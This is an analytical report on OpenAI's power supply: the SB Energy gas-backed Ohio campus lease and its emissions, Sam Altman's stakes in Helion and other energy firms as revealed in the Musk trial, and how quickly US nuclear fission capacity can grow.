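Accounts of the lease have confused the two figures or left them unexplained. Deutscher's headline refers to OpenAI leasing a 10-gigawatt campus. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gives both figures in consecutive sentences without explaining them. By SB Energy's account, there is no remaining 2 GW to lease to a second tenant, though Forster's statement that OpenAI would lease "most of" the campus suggests there might be.

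The planned gas plant would have a capacity of 9.2 GW, which is 0.8 GW less than the promised 10 GW. The first phase, which is to run on the existing grid, is also 0.8 GW. The developers may be counting that 0.8 GW toward the total, though SB Energy describes all 10 GW as new in its release.

### What the campus would use and emit

OpenAI has not published an estimate of the campus's yearly electricity use. Running constantly at its full 10 GW, the campus would use 87.6 TWh a year, nearly half of what Smith and colleagues estimate all American data centres used in 2024. Real use would be lower, so the table also shows the result if the campus drew half of its maximum on average, the share of connection capacity that Smith and colleagues estimate data centres use nationally. A company that has paid for this many AI chips will probably try to use them more heavily than that.

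| Assumption | Electricity per year | One-gigawatt reactors needed, at a 90 per cent capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GW of computers at full load, no overheads | 70 TWh | 9 |
| 10 GW at full load | 88 TWh | 11 |
| 10 GW at half load | 44 TWh | 6 |

These are matches of energy over a year. A site that relied on nothing but reactors would need extra ones to cover refuelling.

The carbon dioxide depends on how hard the gas plant runs and how efficient it is. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat. A modern plant that uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine turns roughly half the heat into electricity, so it emits about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity:

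9.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.36 tonnes per MWh ≈ 29 million tonnes a year

That is about what six million American cars emit in a year, based on the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of 4.6 tonnes for a typical car. At half load the plant would emit 14.5 million tonnes. If the developers chose simpler turbines, which are quicker to install but turn only about a third of the heat into electricity, it would emit about 44 million tonnes at full load. None of these totals includes methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas is burned.

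### Doubts about the gas plant

SB Energy announced its plan for the gas plant in February 2026, according to Bloomberg, at an estimated cost of $33 billion, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Altman gave his Delhi interview that same month, and OpenAI had become a part-owner of SB Energy in January. When OpenAI joined the Ohio project in August, Altman took a lease whose power plan was already public and almost all gas. The timing doesn't show that he had chosen gas for the project by February.

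It is uncertain whether anyone will build the plant. Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, reported that analysts saw "more potential pitfalls than promise" in it. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism, describing how SB Energy's prospectus distances the company from the plant its campus depends on. The company wrote, "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". An affiliate of SoftBank is developing them, and the US government will own them. SB Energy added that nobody had yet financed, constructed or contracted them.

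Two weeks earlier, the company's press release had said that SB Energy and SoftBank "will build" at least 10 GW of generation. Both statements can be true, since SoftBank's affiliate could build what SB Energy doesn't own. But a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, so the prospectus's wording deserves more weight than a press release's.

Some of the money may come from the trade agreement between the United States and Japan. SB Energy applied for help from a federal programme that coordinates permits for large projects. In its application, *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, the company wrote that the Department of Commerce had awarded the gas plant funding under the trade agreement. The later prospectus still calls the plant unfinanced, presumably because an award of funding is not a completed financing.

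SB Energy's experience is another weak point. Latitude Media found that in June 2026 the company was operating about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects in California and Texas, but no gas plants or data centres. Latitude Media also doubted that PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and much of the eastern United States, could supply the whole campus if the gas plant failed, because PJM is already short of capacity.

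In the permit notice, SB Energy cited a team of more than 250 people, 13 power projects totalling 5.8 GW completed or under construction, and over $17 billion raised from lenders. That record is real but mostly concerns solar farms and batteries, which are simpler to build than a gas plant of this size. SB Energy also claimed in the notice to have a "proven execution track record" in operating gigawatt-scale data centres, but it told investors in its prospectus that it had no data centre in operation. The federal government has also publicly backed the project. According to Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, assistant energy secretary Tim Walsh travelled to Cincinnati in October to promote it.

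The site shows little visible progress so far. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March. SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit on 27 May and told Ohio's environmental agency that it planned to start construction in October. Quartr's November summary still listed the campus as "not under construction".

If the gas plant fails, the campus would probably be smaller or delayed, and OpenAI would not owe rent on the unbuilt buildings. The published terms would not require the developers to replace the gas with a cleaner source.

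### The three sources Altman named

No fission plant appears in OpenAI's Ohio announcement, SB Energy's release and permit notice, or the published accounts of its prospectus. That doesn't rule out a nuclear contract elsewhere, because Oracle, Microsoft and the other companies that run OpenAI's data centres sign many of the power contracts, and not all of those are public. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a restarted reactor, but nothing links that power to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's own agreements with Helion are for fusion.

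OpenAI will use some nuclear electricity anyway. Georgia Power owns part of the Vogtle nuclear plant, and PJM's grid has many reactors, so a data centre connected to either will run partly on nuclear power. But those reactors already served other customers. When a data centre adds demand, another plant has to run more, and in the United States that is often a gas plant. A contract that pays for a new reactor, or keeps open one that would otherwise close, would be much closer to what Altman called for.

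Wind and solar are a little better represented. The Wisconsin projects are supposed to include both, and the Michigan campus is to have batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. OpenAI also part-owns SB Energy, which has a solar business that mostly serves others. According to SiliconANGLE, SB Energy's 900-megawatt solar farm in Texas supplies a Google data centre. The company is also building two battery sites in California, one of them with 580 megawatts of solar panels. Quartr says the company sells power to outside buyers under long-term contracts, and none of the plants named in these accounts supplies OpenAI.

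SB Energy's operating projects would also be far too small to power the Ohio campus. If all 2.2 GW were solar farms with a capacity factor of 25 per cent, they would generate about 4.8 TWh a year, between 5 and 6 per cent of the 87.6 TWh the campus would use at full load. Matching that use with solar would take 40 GW of panels, plus batteries to supply power at night.

OpenAI's Ohio project matches Altman's "Short-term, natural gas" answer to Tyler Cowen better than his Delhi statement. But the project is hard to call short-term, because the lease lasts 20 years and investors who put $33 billion into a gas plant will expect it to run for decades.

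### Who pays for the grid

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two main ways. The utility may spend money on lines and substations and spread the cost over all its customers, or the extra demand may push up the price of electricity itself. OpenAI's promises address the first much more clearly than the second.

OpenAI made its general pledge in January 2026, a week after a similar one from Microsoft. It promised to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site, "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices", as quoted by Bisnow. The promised methods include paying for grid upgrades and adding new power supplies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details were unclear. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) pointed out that a data centre's overall effect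 on a household is disputed, because lower property taxes sometimes offset higher energy bills.

In March, OpenAI and six other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to *Seven Tech Giants Sign White House Pledge*, they agreed to build, buy or bring new power generation for their data centres instead of drawing on existing grid capacity, to pay for the necessary infrastructure upgrades, and to negotiate separate electricity rates that they would pay whether or not they used the power.

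The Ohio plan fits the second of those terms well. OpenAI says that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and transmission lines, at least $4.2 billion, and that none of it will reach other customers' bills. The first 800 megawatts fit less well with the promise to bring new generation, because that phase is to rely mostly on the existing grid. The developers could still pay for new plants elsewhere in the region by 2028, but their announcements don't describe any. Adding 800 megawatts of demand to a grid already short of capacity could raise the price of power for everybody, even if SB Energy pays for all the upgrades and lines.

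OpenAI has made similar offers in other states. In July, Collins reported that it was willing to make commitments to residents near its Georgia site to avoid the opposition other projects had met. In August, Ruddarraju (2026), OpenAI's chief technology officer for computing, wrote to the governor of Texas that AI infrastructure should "pay its own way" and support a reliable grid. A Gallup survey from March, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, found that 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* that by November OpenAI was also trying to win people over by renaming the buildings.

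None of this gives an Ohio household an obvious way to make OpenAI keep its word. A public pledge has legal force only as far as it appears in a contract, a permit or a state-approved electricity rate. OpenAI says it will work with residents on an "Ohio Community Compact" that would turn its principles into specific public measures, but it hadn't settled the contents when it announced the lease. It also promised a yearly report on the project's energy and water use, hiring and community spending. The energy figures would let outsiders check how much power the campus uses. To check the promise about bills, they would also need to see the contract with AEP and know what the regional price of power would have been without the campus.

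## What court papers show about Altman's energy investments

When Altman called for a fast move to nuclear, wind and solar power in February 2026, he chaired the fusion company Helion and owned about a third of it. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, according to papers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI has made two agreements with Helion about future electricity, but neither company has announced a final supply contract. The trial ended in May 2026 without a ruling on whether Altman had handled the conflict of interest properly.

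### What he owns

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and other leaders of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. On 12 May 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, California, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed a list of Altman's investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) names all nine, and Helion is the only energy company among them. The three largest stakes, in Helion, the financial software company Stripe and the drug developer Retro Biosciences, total about $2.5 billion, and Helion accounts for about two-thirds of that.

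The list leaves out companies that hadn't dealt with OpenAI, so it doesn't cover everything Altman owns in energy. His known and reported interests are:

| Company | Business | Altman's role | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion | Investor from 2015, chair from 2015 to March 2026 | About a third, worth $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 |
| Oklo | Small modular fission reactors | Early investor, chair until April 2025 | Not on the court list |
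| Exowatt | Solar power with heat storage | Investor | Not on the court list |
| SB Energy | Solar, batteries and data centres | Reportedly an early investor | Not on the court list |

The amount Altman had invested in Helion was known before the trial, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* noted in March 2026 that he had never disclosed the precise size of his stake. Under cross-examination he confirmed that it was roughly a third, according to GeekWire. He had become Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator, the start-up programme he then ran. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round, his largest personal investment according to Axios (2024).

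Altman's investment firm Hydrazine Capital was an early backer of Oklo. Oklo went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC Acquisition Corp, a shell company Altman had founded for that kind of merger, and the deal raised $306 million. He stepped down as Oklo's chair in April 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest if OpenAI bought power from the company. Oklo's order book of about 15 GW comes from Meta and the data centre company Switch, not from OpenAI.

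It is unclear how much of Oklo Altman still owns. A director of a listed company has to report trades in its shares, but an ordinary shareholder with less than 5 per cent generally doesn't, so he could have sold shares since leaving the board without disclosing it. Exowatt is privately held and doesn't publish its shareholders' stakes.

The SB Energy stake is the least certain of the four. It rests on a line from CNBC, repeated in Powering It All's newsletter about the Ohio site, *Nvidia backing $105 billion in financing for OpenAI data center* (2026), which describes Altman as an early investor but gives no date or amount. SB Energy's absence from the court list doesn't disprove the stake. The list's valuations date from 31 December 2025, and OpenAI announced its first lease with SB Energy the following month. Altman could have invested after the valuation date, sold his shares before it,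 or held them through a fund. SB Energy's prospectus has to name anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of the company, so a large stake should be easy to confirm there.

### How OpenAI came to deal with Helion

Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. At the time, he was both chief executive of OpenAI, the possible buyer, and chairman of Helion, the possible seller.

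Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, remembered a proposal for a large energy supply agreement with Helion as "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". According to Local News Matters (2026), she said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She also said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also had money in Helion, disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote. Zilis has four children with Musk and once worked for him, which is a reason to be careful with her criticism. Those ties also make her evidence on disclosure more persuasive, because it helped the side opposing Musk.

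News outlets reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Helion were negotiating. Axios, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Altman had recused himself from the talks because of his personal interest. The companies signed a first agreement that year. According to GeekWire, Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the 2024 agreement gave OpenAI a chance to do so later.

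Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, half of a planned $1 billion funding round. The proposed terms valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times its valuation in the previous round. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Helion was short of cash at the time and behind on its technical promises. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some stayed out of the internal channel for discussing the deal because they worried that their messages could become evidence in court. OpenAI declined to invest.

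The same investigation found that Altman had asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally. Helion (2025) listed a SoftBank fund among the new investors in its January 2025 round. Recusal at OpenAI does not address this sort of conflict, because OpenAI's board had no say in whether SoftBank invested in Helion. SoftBank had an obvious reason to listen to OpenAI's chief executive when it was about to invest in his company, though it may simply have liked Helion.

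On 23 March 2026, a month after the Delhi interview, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He wrote on X that he would keep a financial interest and "still be recused from negotiations", according to Business Today.

### Whether OpenAI has a contract for fusion power

On the day Altman left Helion's board, Axios reported the terms under discussion. Lamba (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*. OpenAI would be guaranteed a share of Helion's output, initially 12.5 per cent, and would receive the equivalent of 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. The figures came from one unnamed person.

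These are very large quantities for a company that has never sold electricity. The 50 GW would be five times the generation planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The Next Web calculated that 5 GW would require roughly 100 of Helion's planned 50-megawatt machines. If that 5 GW were 12.5 per cent of Helion's output, the company would need 40 GW in total by 2030, or 800 machines. Perhaps the percentage applies only to the first few machines and the gigawatts to a later stage. Before these talks, Helion's commercial commitments were 50 megawatts for Microsoft, starting in 2028, and a 500-megawatt plant for the steelmaker Nucor.

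Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement between OpenAI and Helion, signed in March 2026, but was not familiar with its details. The Journal, as cited by Business Today, described a right for OpenAI to buy up to 50 GW by 2035, which OpenAI would not be obliged to use. A power purchase agreement would normally commit both sides to a price and a plant, and the talks Axios described still depended on basic conditions such as choosing a site.

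Helion's statements also suggest that it has no final contract with OpenAI. In March a spokesperson said that Helion had announced no customers beyond Microsoft and Nucor. In May, after Altman testified, Helion still referred to "a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI".

Even so, Helion cited the option in conversations with prospective investors, according to the Journal's investigation. OpenAI can therefore help raise the value of Altman's shares even if it buys no electricity and Helion has none to sell.

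### What the stake is worth

In June 2026, Helion raised $465 million from investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of $15.5 billion, Mathur reported for Reuters. Its previous round, in January 2025, valued the company at $5.425 billion. Both valuations include the money raised in the round.

New shares dilute the existing owners, so Altman's stake did not rise by quite as much as the headline valuation. Subtracting the new money leaves the value of the shares that existed before the round:

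$1.65 billion × ($15.5 billion − $0.465 billion) ÷ $5.425 billion ≈ $4.6 billion

The same method gives a figure for the deal that OpenAI turned down, if the $35 billion valuation included the planned $1 billion of new money:

| Helion's valuation | Date | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | January 2025 | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion | June 2026 | about $4.6 billion |
| $35 billion | proposed, never agreed | about $10.3 billion |

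Dilution was minor. The new investors received 3 per cent of Helion, so an owner of 30 per cent before the round had about 29 per cent afterwards. The calculation also assumes that Altman neither bought nor sold shares and that Helion issued no other shares between the two rounds, for example to its staff.

The class of Altman's shares is a bigger uncertainty. Investors in a late round usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. A headline valuation prices every share as if it carried the newest investors' rights, but older shares often lack them. The court figure is slight evidence of this. A third of $5.425 billion would be $1.81 billion, about 10 per cent more than the $1.65 billion on the list. Either Altman owned closer to 30 per cent, or whoever valued the stake applied a discount. The estimate of $4.6 billion holds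 in both cases, provided that any discount stayed the same.

All of this wealth is on paper, in a company with no revenue, but Business Today reports that Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit and used the money for further investments. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024. A rise in Helion's valuation can therefore increase his wealth more than an equal rise in OpenAI's.

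In the autumn, Helion added $35 million to its June round, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). In October, the US Department of Commerce announced a potential $175 million award to help Helion develop chips that can handle the large electrical pulses in its machines (Stiffler, 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*). *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the government would receive a non-voting stake in return. At the June valuation, that stake would be about 1 per cent. Stenlund still put Altman's share at around a third.

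### What recusal covered

Molo asked Altman what recusing himself had meant in practice. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he had not signed the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides".

Under that narrow definition, Altman could suggest a deal with Helion, tell the board it was a good one and propose a $500 million investment, and still count as recused as long as others made the final choice. He testified that he did the first two, and the Journal reported that he did the third. In his March post on X, he promised a broader recusal that also included staying out of negotiations.

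Altman used the phrase "well-discussed standard corporate recusal" to describe his role in a deal with Reddit that he helped negotiate. He had a large stake in the social media company when OpenAI negotiated a content agreement with it in 2024. He said that OpenAI's board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms.

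Altman has a fair defence. Company law commonly allows a deal in which an executive has a stake if directors with no stake in it know about the conflict and approve it. According to Zilis, the directors knew about Helion. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman told the court he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. OpenAI also refused his request for $500 million, which is an example of the safeguard working.

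But before a final vote, staff have to choose which suppliers to study and how hard to bargain, and they know what the chief executive wants. Altman acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he was also chairing Helion, an energy company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI passed over a better supplier to favor Helion. OpenAI hasn't published the agreements or the alternatives it considered, so outsiders can't easily check.

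The evidence on how fully Altman disclosed his investments is also mixed. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, some directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his investments, according to the Journal. He returned within days, and a new board set up an audit committee and stricter conflict rules but never made the details public. Zilis's testimony and the directors' complaint can both be accurate if Altman told them about Helion but not about enough of his other holdings, which include hundreds of start-ups.

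OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has maintained that Altman was transparent about his investments. The Next Web dates that defence to Microsoft's 2023 agreement with Helion, but Taylor became chairman that November, six months after the agreement. He has first-hand knowledge of what the new board knew, but not of what the previous board had learned in 2022. Helion called Altman a longtime champion of the company. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that he had recused himself and had left Helion's board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore partnerships.

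### The trial and the investigations

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they never reached the question of self-dealing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Fortune (2026). Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported. The outcome doesn't vindicate or condemn Altman's dealings with Helion, but the evidence is still useful because Altman gave his account under oath and faced a hostile lawyer.

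On 8 May, before the verdict, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about whether companies use charitable money to inflate the value of start-ups in which their executives hold shares. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. Comer took his facts about Helion from the Journal's investigation, so his letter doesn't corroborate its findings. His concern closely fits the $500 million proposal, but OpenAI rejected it.

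Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They worried that state pension schemes would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once those shares were on the market and in funds that pool many companies' shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to publicly disclose its executives' conflicts and transactions. The Commission declined to comment, and neither letter is a finding of wrongdoing.

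A prospectus would clear up much of this. American rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe sizeable transactions in which its executives have a material interest, and the Helion agreements seem likely to qualify. But OpenAI filed confidentially in June, as Ghaffary and Lipschultz reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (2026).

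### Interest and sincerity

Altman was enthusiastic about nuclear power before the chatbot boom began, so he can't have taken it up in order to sell electricity to that market. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that he recommends nuclear power because he has invested in it. In 2014, as president of Y Combinator, he said he wanted to put more money into energy companies, particularly nuclear ones, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. He first invested in Helion in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, and put in the $375 million a year before ChatGPT appeared.

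His public statements have been consistent since. In May 2023 he told an audience it "should be excited" about Helion and linked the company to AI, Fortune (2023) reported. Becker (2025) quotes him as saying in January 2025 that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years. A week before Altman called for new power "very quickly" in the Delhi interview, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) that Altman tends to ask him, "How do we move faster?"

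Altman's investment of $375 million of his own money in Helion is much better evidence that he believed in its technology than praise in an interview would be, but it only shows what he believed in 2021. His later statements are weaker evidence because, once he had invested, he stood to gain if others came to share his view. With billions of dollars at stake, an investor who had begun to doubt Helion in 2025 would have had a strong reason not to say so. Sincere investors also fool themselves, because it is unpleasant to notice that a large bet is going badly.

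Altman's remarks in Delhi only loosely match his energy investments. He named wind, but none of his known energy holdings is a wind company. Four months earlier he had told Tyler Cowen that the short-term answer was natural gas, which would not benefit Helion or Oklo. If he does own part of SB Energy, however, his financial interests don't all favour the same source of power, because he also stands to profit from an Ohio campus that is supposed to run mostly on gas.

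Much of the criticism also applies even if Altman is sincere. Conflict-of-interest rules cover honest executives too, because a person who truly believes in Helion may be a poor judge of whether OpenAI should put $500 million into it. The employees who doubted Helion's technology could think Altman might be wrong without thinking he was lying.

Altman's stake is a good reason to look for evidence about nuclear power from people who don't share it. The stake doesn't show that his call was mistaken, because ownership doesn't determine how long a reactor takes to build.

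## What the construction record shows about the speed of nuclear fission

The United States can probably add 2 to 4 GW of fission power by the end of 2030, nearly all of it from reactors that already exist. That would cover at most 7 per cent of the growth in American data centres' electricity use that Smith and colleagues forecast between 2024 and 2030. By 2035 the total added could be 5 to 12 GW, depending mostly on whether American builders can work faster than they did on their last two large reactors, which took more than ten years each. A recent Chinese reactor took just over five.

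### More power from running reactors

The fastest route is an uprate, which increases the output of an operating reactor. Google's *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026) explains that the owner modernises the turbines, steam generators and digital controls. If the reactor itself will produce more heat, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, must approve the change. The plant already has a site, trained staff and a grid connection, so the owner skips most of the slow steps of building a new one.

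In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year power purchase agreement with the plant owner Constellation to support uprates that should add 890 megawatts at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026), Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, which works out to about $4.8 billion per gigawatt. Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028, and Corio expects all 890 megawatts before the end of 2032. Even uprates, the fastest route, therefore need about six years to add slightly less than one large reactor's output.

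Other uprates are smaller. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, reports that Amazon has signed a 20-year agreement to support a 190-megawatt expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Google is also backing about 96 megawatts of uprates at two Georgia plants.

The Department of Energy (DOE) wants 5 GW from uprates and restarts by 2030. Corio expects Google's agreements to supply nearly a quarter of that, or up to 1.25 GW, by the end of the decade. Google says the agreements total more than 1.5 GW, so some of it will arrive after the deadline.

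Uprates have a long record of success, so these promises are more believable than most in the industry. The NRC has approved roughly 8 GW of them since the 1970s, but that took almost 50 years, and owners have already made many of the easier improvements. Some of the new uprates still need permission. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*, Constellation was due to file an uprate application in the last quarter of 2026 for a reactor it had not named.

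### Restarting closed plants

Three American nuclear plants that closed between 2019 and 2022 are preparing to reopen. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the attempt unprecedented. Together they would supply 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

| Plant | Capacity | Closed | Owner's target for restart | Main buyer |
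|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Originally late 2025, now overdue | Electricity cooperatives |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Before the end of 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Just over 600 MW | 2020 | Early 2029 | Google |

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec took it over in 2022 to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it, later with a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported Holtec's July 2026 announcement that it had finished the last major projects. Holtec began loading fuel at the end of August.

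Then a fuel assembly, one of the 204 bundles of fuel rods that make up the core, tilted after the loading machine released it. Holtec announced on 21 September that it had stopped work. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve the assembly. *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* (Arney, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited in late October and hoped for a restart by the end of November. *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026) reported a similar forecast.

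On 30 November the reactor was fully fuelled but cold. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurise the cooling water, and bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. It would then have to connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The restart, which Holtec had planned for 2025, was unfinished four and a half years after the plant closed, but that is less than half the time it took to build either of the last two American reactors.

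Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation first planned to reopen it in 2028. The company now aims to produce electricity there before the end of 2027, according to Acharya (2026), in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*.

An old plant can still lack a grid connection. Federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants, in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). In 2024 Constellation estimated that the project would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion per gigawatt, well under half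 the price of Google's uprates.

Restarting a closed nuclear plant is cheap and fairly quick, but hardly any more can be restarted because most other closed American reactors are too far dismantled.

### Large new reactors

The United States has finished three reactors since 2000. The last two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are AP1000s, a large design by the American company Westinghouse. Their owners planned to open them in 2016 and 2017 at a cost of about $14 billion, but the reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost around $35 billion, or nearly $16 billion per gigawatt.

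Work at Vogtle began before the detailed design was complete, and prefabricated sections arrived late or needed rework. Losses on Vogtle and on two more AP1000 reactors in South Carolina drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. The owners of the South Carolina reactors abandoned them that year after spending about $9 billion.

Construction times usually run from the first pouring of concrete for the reactor building to the start of commercial operation:

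| Reactor | Design | First concrete | Commercial operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | AP1000 | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | Hualong One | October 2019 | January 2025 | 5.2 |
| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | APR1400 | July 2012 | December 2022 | 10.4 |
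| Shin Hanul 2, South Korea | APR1400 | June 2013 | April 2024 | 10.8 |

China's speed advantage is smaller for reactors of the same design. Sanmen 1, the first AP1000 anywhere, took Chinese builders more than nine years. Zhangzhou 1 uses a Chinese design that crews had already built elsewhere. So experience with a design probably explains much of the gap, along with China's steady orders and state financing.

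South Korea's two APR1400 reactors at Shin Hanul took as long to build as Vogtle, even though the country has a reputation for building reactors quickly and had already finished others of the same design. Extra safety checks and a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power slowed the work. South Korean companies also built four APR1400s in the United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear plants before. Each took between eight and just over nine years, but because the work overlapped, all four were running about 12 years after the first concrete was poured.

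If a company had poured the first concrete for a large American reactor in December 2026, the reactor would open in early 2032 at the pace of China's Zhangzhou plant and in spring 2037 at Vogtle's. Large new reactors therefore can't power American data centres by 2030, even if they are built at Chinese speed.

China's government approved ten or eleven reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, and builders began work on a third unit at Taishan in November 2026. If these projects each take five or six years, China will be opening about 10 GW a year around 2030. Altman's "we" in Delhi may have meant the whole world. If so, a fast move to nuclear power is already happening in China.

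### What sets the pace

Vogtle's owners applied for their licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. A faster regulator could save a year or two, but the builders lost more time than that after licensing.

The reactor vessel of a large plant is a steel container weighing several hundred tonnes. Only a few forges in the world can make its biggest pieces, and buyers have to order them years ahead. Smaller reactors need smaller vessels, but manufacturers still have to set up production. Prior (2026), in Foreign Policy Journal, reports that the small-reactor company NuScale has begun making its first parts with the manufacturer Doosan.

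Skilled labour is scarce because nuclear plants need large numbers of the same welders, pipefitters and electricians as gas plants and data centres. Vogtle employed about 9,000 people on site at its peak. Constellation expects its uprates for Google to create about 7,200 construction jobs, so even uprates, the easiest route, will take workers away from other projects.

Most reactors run on uranium in which up to 5 per cent is the type that splits easily. Many advanced designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), in which that share is between 5 and 20 per cent. For years, Russia was the only commercial supplier. TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, delayed its first plant by at least two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off its supply.

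Delay also raises the cost of borrowing, because a plant earns nothing until it runs. Suppose a builder spends the same amount at the end of each year and pays interest on all of it until the plant opens:

amount owed ÷ amount spent = ((1 + r)^T − 1) ÷ (r × T)

Here r is the interest rate and T is the number of years. At 7 per cent, interest adds 15 per cent to the bill for a five-year project and 38 per cent for a ten-year one. Investors who remember Vogtle may also demand a higher rate, which would make the next reactor harder to start.

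### Small and advanced reactors

Developers of small modular reactors hope to avoid many of these problems by building identical units in factories. Nobody in North America has finished a commercial unit yet, so this approach is untested there.

The most useful test is under way at Darlington in Canada, where Ontario Power Generation is building a 300-megawatt reactor that it hoped to finish by 2030. In 2025 it estimated that the first unit and the shared site work would cost 7.7 billion Canadian dollars, and that all four planned units would cost 20.9 billion, or about 17 billion per gigawatt. In November 2026 it was preparing to revise the first unit's timeline and cost.

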